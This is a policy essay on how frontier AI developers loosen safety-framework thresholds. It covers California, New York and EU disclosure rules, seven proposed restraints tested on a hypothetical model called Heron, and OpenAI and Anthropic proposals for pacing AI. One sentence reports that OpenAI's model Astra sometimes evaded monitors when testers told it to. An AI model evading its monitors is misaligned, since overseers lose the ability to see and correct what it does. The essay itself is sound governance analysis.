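*Silent Revision* compares the files themselves rather than relying only on changelogs. Most of the nine silent replacements it found were harmless, but somebody had to read all nine to find the two with material changes. The method also works only if someone saved the earlier file.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores what the frameworks contain, and it found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. A single overall score can hide a weakened commitment. Suppose a scorer gives the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, up to 10 points on each of ten criteria. The developer loosens its weapons threshold, and its score for thresholds falls from 8 to 3. It also improves its incident reporting and whistleblower protection, gaining 3 points for each. The total rises by 1 point even though the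 developer has removed the duty that would have delayed Heron.

METR has examined decisions as well as documents. Using unpublished material, it found the mistake in Anthropic's staff survey and calculated how close the July models were to the research threshold, which it could not have done by comparing policy texts. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and other outsiders cannot repeat the work when Anthropic redacts the most informative evidence.

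### California's 30-day rule

Williams and Freund point out that the companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, turned some of those practices into legal duties.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger updates. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification on its website within 30 days.

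The section does not define "material", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. If a company made an edit like the one in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy to the framework it publishes under this law, it could call the edit a clarification and publish no justification. A regulator could answer that the edit is material because a new baseline for measuring AI progress changes when the duties begin.

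The deadline also allows a developer to release a model before explaining a threshold change. Heron's developer could loosen its threshold on 1 June, release Heron on 2 June and publish its reasons on 1 July. It would have to publish a report summarising its risk assessments under the framework by the release date, but readers might not yet have the new framework it relied on.

Developers publish the justification, and no official has to approve it. They regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but this section of the law does not require them to send it revised frameworks.

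The RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Even for a company just above that amount, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. A four-month delay could cost far more than the penalty, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

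Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a threshold is legally binding while it remains in force. Releasing Heron in breach of the old threshold would violate the law, but its developer could loosen the threshold first and would only have to explain the change. The law therefore does little to stop a company from rewriting a threshold it would otherwise breach.

The law limits how a developer can explain a revision, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the company manages it and about compliance with the framework. It exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. A convenient but arguable reason would probably qualify for this exception, while a claim that an obvious loosening changed nothing might not.

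The rule covers a change of tests only if the change modifies the framework. Changing the questions, pass mark or decision rule does so if the framework specifies them. If the framework requires only "appropriate evaluations", the developer can replace the questions without modifying it. The developer must summarise the assessments and their results in the report that accompanies a new model, but the law does not require a comparison with the old tests. Anthropic, for instance, reported the lower pass mark for its virus trial in its account of the tests, not in its policy.

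### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same trigger and 30-day deadline as California's law, and it also requires the developer to publish its justification on its website. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. The added detail may leave developers less room to change a test without changing the framework's text.

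The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement and failing to follow one's own framework. Morrison Foerster reports that the earlier limits were $10 million and $30 million. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

New York will also have an office that may consider rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which would give a regulator its own dated copies. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team in November, and that large developers must register by 1 January. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

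The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to keeping their safety framework up to date and notifying the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. They only have to publish summaries, and only "as necessary".

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the AI Office must treat companies' submissions as confidential where EU law requires. The Office can therefore learn more than the public. Its officials might see that a company has loosened a threshold while the public sees a summary that looks much the same as before.

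The code also deals with tests more directly than the state laws do. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model and on how the company assessed its risks, and keep that report current. The AI Office could compare reports on two models and notice that a company had made its tests easier to pass, even if the framework had not changed. The public could not do this from summaries that leave out the tests.

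Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the underlying law, the AI Act, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, including powers to demand information, access models and recall them. A recall would hurt most developers far more than a $1 million penalty.

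### Two frameworks in one company

These duties may not cover the thresholds that have attracted the most attention. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law and its public summary under the EU code, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as a separate document for its own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic says in a footnote to version 3.4 that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". A company could therefore rewrite its voluntary policy and argue that it had not modified the document covered by the law.

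Companies have decent reasons to keep two documents. The laws cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's voluntary framework. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company might also make fewer ambitious promises if breaking any of them could lead to a penalty. But the public has heard most about the voluntary promises, which a company can weaken without the same legal duty to explain why.

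At OpenAI, the two documents overlap enough to limit this for some thresholds. The top cyberattack tier in the compliance document closely matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and the middle weapons tier closely matches the High threshold. If OpenAI raised the Critical cyber threshold only in the Preparedness Framework, anyone could see that the two documents no longer matched. Changing both would probably count as a material modification of the compliance document.

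The duties overlap less, because the compliance document has no counterpart to the Preparedness Framework's halt at the Critical level. Under the compliance document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and may approve continued development of one whose risk is acceptable. OpenAI could therefore remove the halt from the Preparedness Framework without changing the compliance document. The threshold for AI research at five times the 2024 pace also appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

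A regulator might not accept this division. New York defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and both the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy seem to fit. OpenAI says its two documents "together describe" its practices. OpenAI could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has identified which one. The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid, since it covers what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk.

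Writing for regulators has also led OpenAI to include harmful manipulation in its published plans, as one of the four risks in the compliance document. This risk resembles the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and has set no capability tiers for it, preferring to monitor how people use its models after release. If OpenAI later adds a tier and then raises it, the 30-day rule could apply to that change.

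## Proposed restraints on loosening a threshold

California and New York let a developer loosen a threshold first and explain the change up to 30 days later. Seven stronger restraints could apply before the change or alongside it. Two of them, outside review and regulator approval, have prominent backers in AI policy. The other five are mostly extrapolated from clinical trials and public rule-making, so there is little experience of applying them to AI developers. All seven are meant for changes that loosen a threshold, and changes that tighten one could take effect immediately.

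### Notice, the old line and double reporting

Under a notice period, the developer publishes the new wording, the reason for it and the evidence perhaps 60 days before the loosening takes effect. This stops a developer from publishing a revision on the same day as the release it permits, when it is too late for anyone to object. The idea comes from US federal agencies, which usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before the final rule takes effect. The main drawback is that the release of a harmless model may be delayed if the developer finds a mistake in the threshold late. Rivals can also infer from the notice that a model is probably close to the threshold.

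A developer could get around the rule by giving notice of every loosening it might want and then using whichever one it needs. If notices lapsed after three months, the developer could file them again, and outsiders would soon stop reading them.

Judging the current model by the old threshold removes the reward for loosening it at the last minute. This restraint is an extrapolation from Evans's exception for long trials. It can have serious drawbacks if the old threshold was wrong.

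The rule also needs a definition of "current model". Without one, Heron's developer could stop training a week early, revise the threshold, train for one more week and call the result a new model. A definition that covered everything built from the same weights would prevent this, but it could keep a bad threshold in force for a year or more if the company kept building on them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem in defining which uses of computing power a limit should cover. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it, and they would rather it cover too much than too little.

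The least demanding restraint, borrowed from trial reporting, is to report results under both the old and new definitions. This shows when a model's release depends on the revised threshold. OpenAI's *Our principles* promises transparency about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but a reader could know all of that without knowing whether a particular model would have crossed the old threshold. A developer could evade double reporting by running the old test carelessly, with little elicitation, so that the model seems to pass both tests. The developer therefore has to put as much effort into the old test as into the new one.

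### Evidence and approval

A framework could name in advance the evidence that would justify loosening a threshold, such as a trial of a stated size in which novices gain nothing from a model at the threshold. This would make it harder to justify a change with a reason found after a model has crossed the threshold. The draft guideline on adaptive trials has the same requirement for planned changes, and at least one AI developer's policy already names a kind of evidence that could lead to a revision.

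No list will cover every discovery, so a strict version of this rule would sometimes keep a mistaken threshold in place. A slower route for unlisted evidence, with a longer notice period and outside review, would mostly solve that problem. A developer could most easily evade the rule by writing a list so broad that anything qualifies, such as "evidence that our tests overstate risk". It could also run several small trials and publish only the one that meets the condition, unless it had to register them all beforehand.

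A higher approval bar would let the chief executive tighten a threshold alone but require, say, two-thirds of the board to loosen one. Mowshowitz has similarly asked for much better evidence when a rule is loosened while a decision is pending. The voting rule is an extrapolation from constitutions and company charters, which often require more than a simple majority for important changes. It would prevent a few executives from loosening a threshold on their own just before a launch.

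Requiring a board vote to loosen a threshold takes little effort, but it may not achieve much, because directors get most of their information from management. A developer could also combine a loosening with a tightening and call the package neutral, so the board would need to vote on each change separately.

Outside reviewers could examine the unredacted evidence and publish their view of whether it supports the change. They would catch weak reasons that look convincing in a summary. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Reviewing threshold revisions would be a natural addition to the evaluators' listed tasks, which are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements.

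The obvious drawbacks of outside review are the time it takes and the risk to confidentiality. Anthropic has also argued that broad outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by committing to work with them. A developer that chooses its reviewers may choose friendly ones, and it can ignore unfavourable advice. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to comparing such evaluators to banking supervisors, arguing that supervisors have an effect only when backed by serious government penalties.

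Requiring a regulator's approval would stop a company from deciding on its own to loosen a threshold. The US proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would go further and have federal agencies set the hazard levels and the safeguards for each, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The agencies would have six months to publish their scale, which they would test against real incidents. A company could then request a change to a threshold but could not make the change itself.

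Agency approval is slow, and the agency may lack the expertise to judge a subtle argument about virology. The agency may also be wrong, or under political pressure to help a domestic company stay ahead. Developers would have an incentive to describe each change as a clarification that needs no approval, or to change the tests without changing the approved text. Approval would therefore also have to cover the tests and decision rule, and the agency would have to publish its reasons for allowing a loosening.

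### A flaw found in March and a release planned for May

Suppose Heron's developer plans to release the model on 18 May. Under the current framework, the release still has to wait for the four months of outside safeguard testing.

On 9 March, the developer's staff find that scores on the questions are a bad proxy for danger. In a trial with 40 volunteers, people helped by Egret, the older model that scored 58, did no better in the laboratory than people helped by a much weaker model that scored 30. On 16 March, the developer publishes a plan to replace the questions with a laboratory test. In a first run of that test, Heron scores below the new alarm threshold.

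The table shows each restraint applied alone, assuming that the framework had named a trial of 150 people as the evidence needed to replace a test, and that the board and the regulator both agree to the change.

| Restraint | Earliest release | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days' notice | 18 May | The new test and the reason for it, two months ahead |
| Old line for the current model | 16 July | Loosening the rule gained the developer nothing on Heron |
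| Results under both definitions | 18 May | Heron avoids the four-month wait only because the test changed |
| Evidence named in advance | 29 June | Whether the finding holds up in a larger trial |
| Two-thirds board vote on 22 April | 18 May | How the board voted, if the company publishes it |
| Outside review from 25 March to 6 May | 18 May | Whether independent experts accept the reason |
| Regulator's decision within 90 days | 14 June | The regulator's reasons |

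The notice period ends on 15 May, three days before the planned release, so it does not delay a developer that publishes promptly. If the developer had waited until 1 May to disclose the flaw, the notice period would have run until 30 June.

Keeping the old threshold causes the longest delay. Four months of safeguard testing from 16 March would end on 16 July, 59 days after the planned release. If the questions are worthless, that delay is unnecessary. But with only 40 volunteers, the trial could easily have missed a real difference between the two models, in which case the safeguards might be badly needed. A larger trial would take until 29 June, allowing four weeks to recruit, eight to run it and three to analyse the results.

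The public could learn the most from outside review. The reviewers might agree on 6 May that the old questions are a poor test, but report that volunteers had only two days to practise with Heron in the new test, so its low result is weak evidence that it is below the threshold. In a changelog, "the old test is bad" and "Heron is below the threshold" would probably appear as a single finding. If the review is only advisory, the developer can still release Heron on 18 May, but the public will know that it did so against advice.

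With all seven restraints in force, the release date is 16 July, because the old threshold still applies after the other restraints have been met. The other rules would then matter mainly for the next model. A lighter combination of notice, double reporting and advisory review would not delay this developer. Outsiders would learn before the release what had changed, that the release depended on the change, and what experts thought of it. This combination would not stop a developer that was willing to accept the criticism.

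### Strict rules and weak thresholds

The main objection is that if a company expects to be held to a threshold, it may write a vague or weak one, or none. Anthropic has made a similar argument about a later stage, saying that burdensome duties made it reluctant to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

Restraints on loosening a threshold can discourage developers from setting a strict one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a strict threshold will turn out to be too strict. If fixing the mistake takes one month, the expected delay is 0.3 months. If the restraints stretch the fix to eight months, the expected delay is 2.4 months. If the developer would accept at most one month of expected delay for the credibility of a strict threshold, it would set one in the first case but not in the second.

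Some of Anthropic's conduct fits this worry. Its older policies specified safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, but version 3.0 does so only for the next level. The company called the earlier practice "overly rigid". Williams and Freund also note that references to cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under active assessment, disappeared without explanation. But Anthropic was free to revise all of this, so strict revision rules can't have caused these changes. Developers with the same freedom have written both vague and precise thresholds.

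Developers could label a new threshold provisional for its first year. During that year, they could loosen it with short notice and a published reason. If a model came within a set distance of the threshold, the full restraints would apply from then on. This would let developers correct honest early guesses. The rule would need a limit on renewals, so that a company could not keep a threshold provisional forever, and a test for closeness that the company could not quietly postpone.

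Expiry dates would make a developer reconsider old thresholds on a schedule instead of when one becomes inconvenient. In the numerical example, a review that limited the delay to three months would reduce the expected delay to 0.9 months, just low enough for the company to write the strict threshold. The old threshold should stay in force after its expiry date until someone approves a replacement. Otherwise, if Heron's threshold expired on 1 May, the developer could do nothing and still release the model on 18 May.

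Both ideas are extrapolations from sunset clauses and trial periods in ordinary law. Neither would make a company write a threshold. An outside body would have to do that by setting a minimum, as the federal hazard scale would. A vague threshold would then no longer be the safest choice for a developer worried about being held to it.

### OpenAI's limits that can rise

In late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed industry-wide limits that would change over time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as adding that "these limits can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases". Growth in human abilities could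 also justify raising the limits.

A limit can be designed to rise without goalpost-moving. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as a commitment by each company not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. A company that crosses the limit after reaching the milestone has kept its commitment, but one that raises the limit before then because it feels more confident has loosened the rule. Altman's phrase could cover either case, so the wording of the milestone would matter more than the wording of the limit.

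OpenAI has not settled who could raise the limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. OpenAI says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Companies could easily disagree about that, since OpenAI's own Astra sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair if each company can decide for itself that it has met a milestone, but too harsh if the companies agree on firm milestones.

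OpenAI is more specific about measurement and favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next tokens (chunks of text). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers could use this number to compare models and inform shared safety standards. A number is harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "meaningful assistance". OpenAI published its own scores even though they help competitors.

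But companies' models could become more capable without crossing a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 could have allowed most of the progress in those years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely on it more.

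Mowshowitz also objects that scores depend on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 260. If the passage has 130 tokens, the loss is 2 per token and the perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If a second model divides the same passage into 100 tokens with the same total loss, its loss is 2.6 per token and its perplexity is about 13.5. The two models predict the passage equally well, but the second appears much further from the limit. Measuring loss per character on an agreed text would fix this particular problem.

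### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei wants a government agency to have the power to move the limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases possible legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He had already called for mandatory testing in June. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that he also said then that stricter regulation might be needed if AI became more of a threat.

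The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland quotes Amodei as suggesting 60 to 90 days at first, "with discretion for a qualified agency" to increase it substantially. The quoted wording mentions no discretion to shorten the period, which would make tightening easier than loosening. It also doesn't specify what evidence the agency would need to lengthen the period. Lifland estimates that the initial period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would prefer a longer one.

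Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power as a way of pacing AI development. A qualified agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei likes this approach because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh describes the combined powers as close to a licence to train. The evidence for allowing a model would presumably come from the company's risk assessments and from tests by agencies or licensed outsiders. The agency could still loosen a threshold in practice by accepting weaker safeguards as sufficient.

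Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that decisions about what to block will be contested, though he still trusts the government more than the companies to make them. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary decisions. If that process required public reasons for every approval, it would also make thresholds harder to loosen.

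The details of a law could weaken these principles considerably. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported on a confidential draft bill from Anthropic under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Only Congress could change those figures once they were law, which is a strong restraint on loosening the written threshold. But in practice the threshold would depend on how the department estimated the damage a model might do, and a new administration could change the department's methods much more easily.

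Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could set stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. If the federal government wrongly loosened a threshold, a floor would limit the damage because developers would still have to meet any stricter state thresholds.

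Parekh contrasts Amodei's agency with Altman and Brockman's essay, which includes no enforcer. But elsewhere OpenAI has called for mandatory national regulation that is based on capabilities and could evolve with the technology, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Both companies therefore accept in principle that someone else should be able to hold them to a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it has not.
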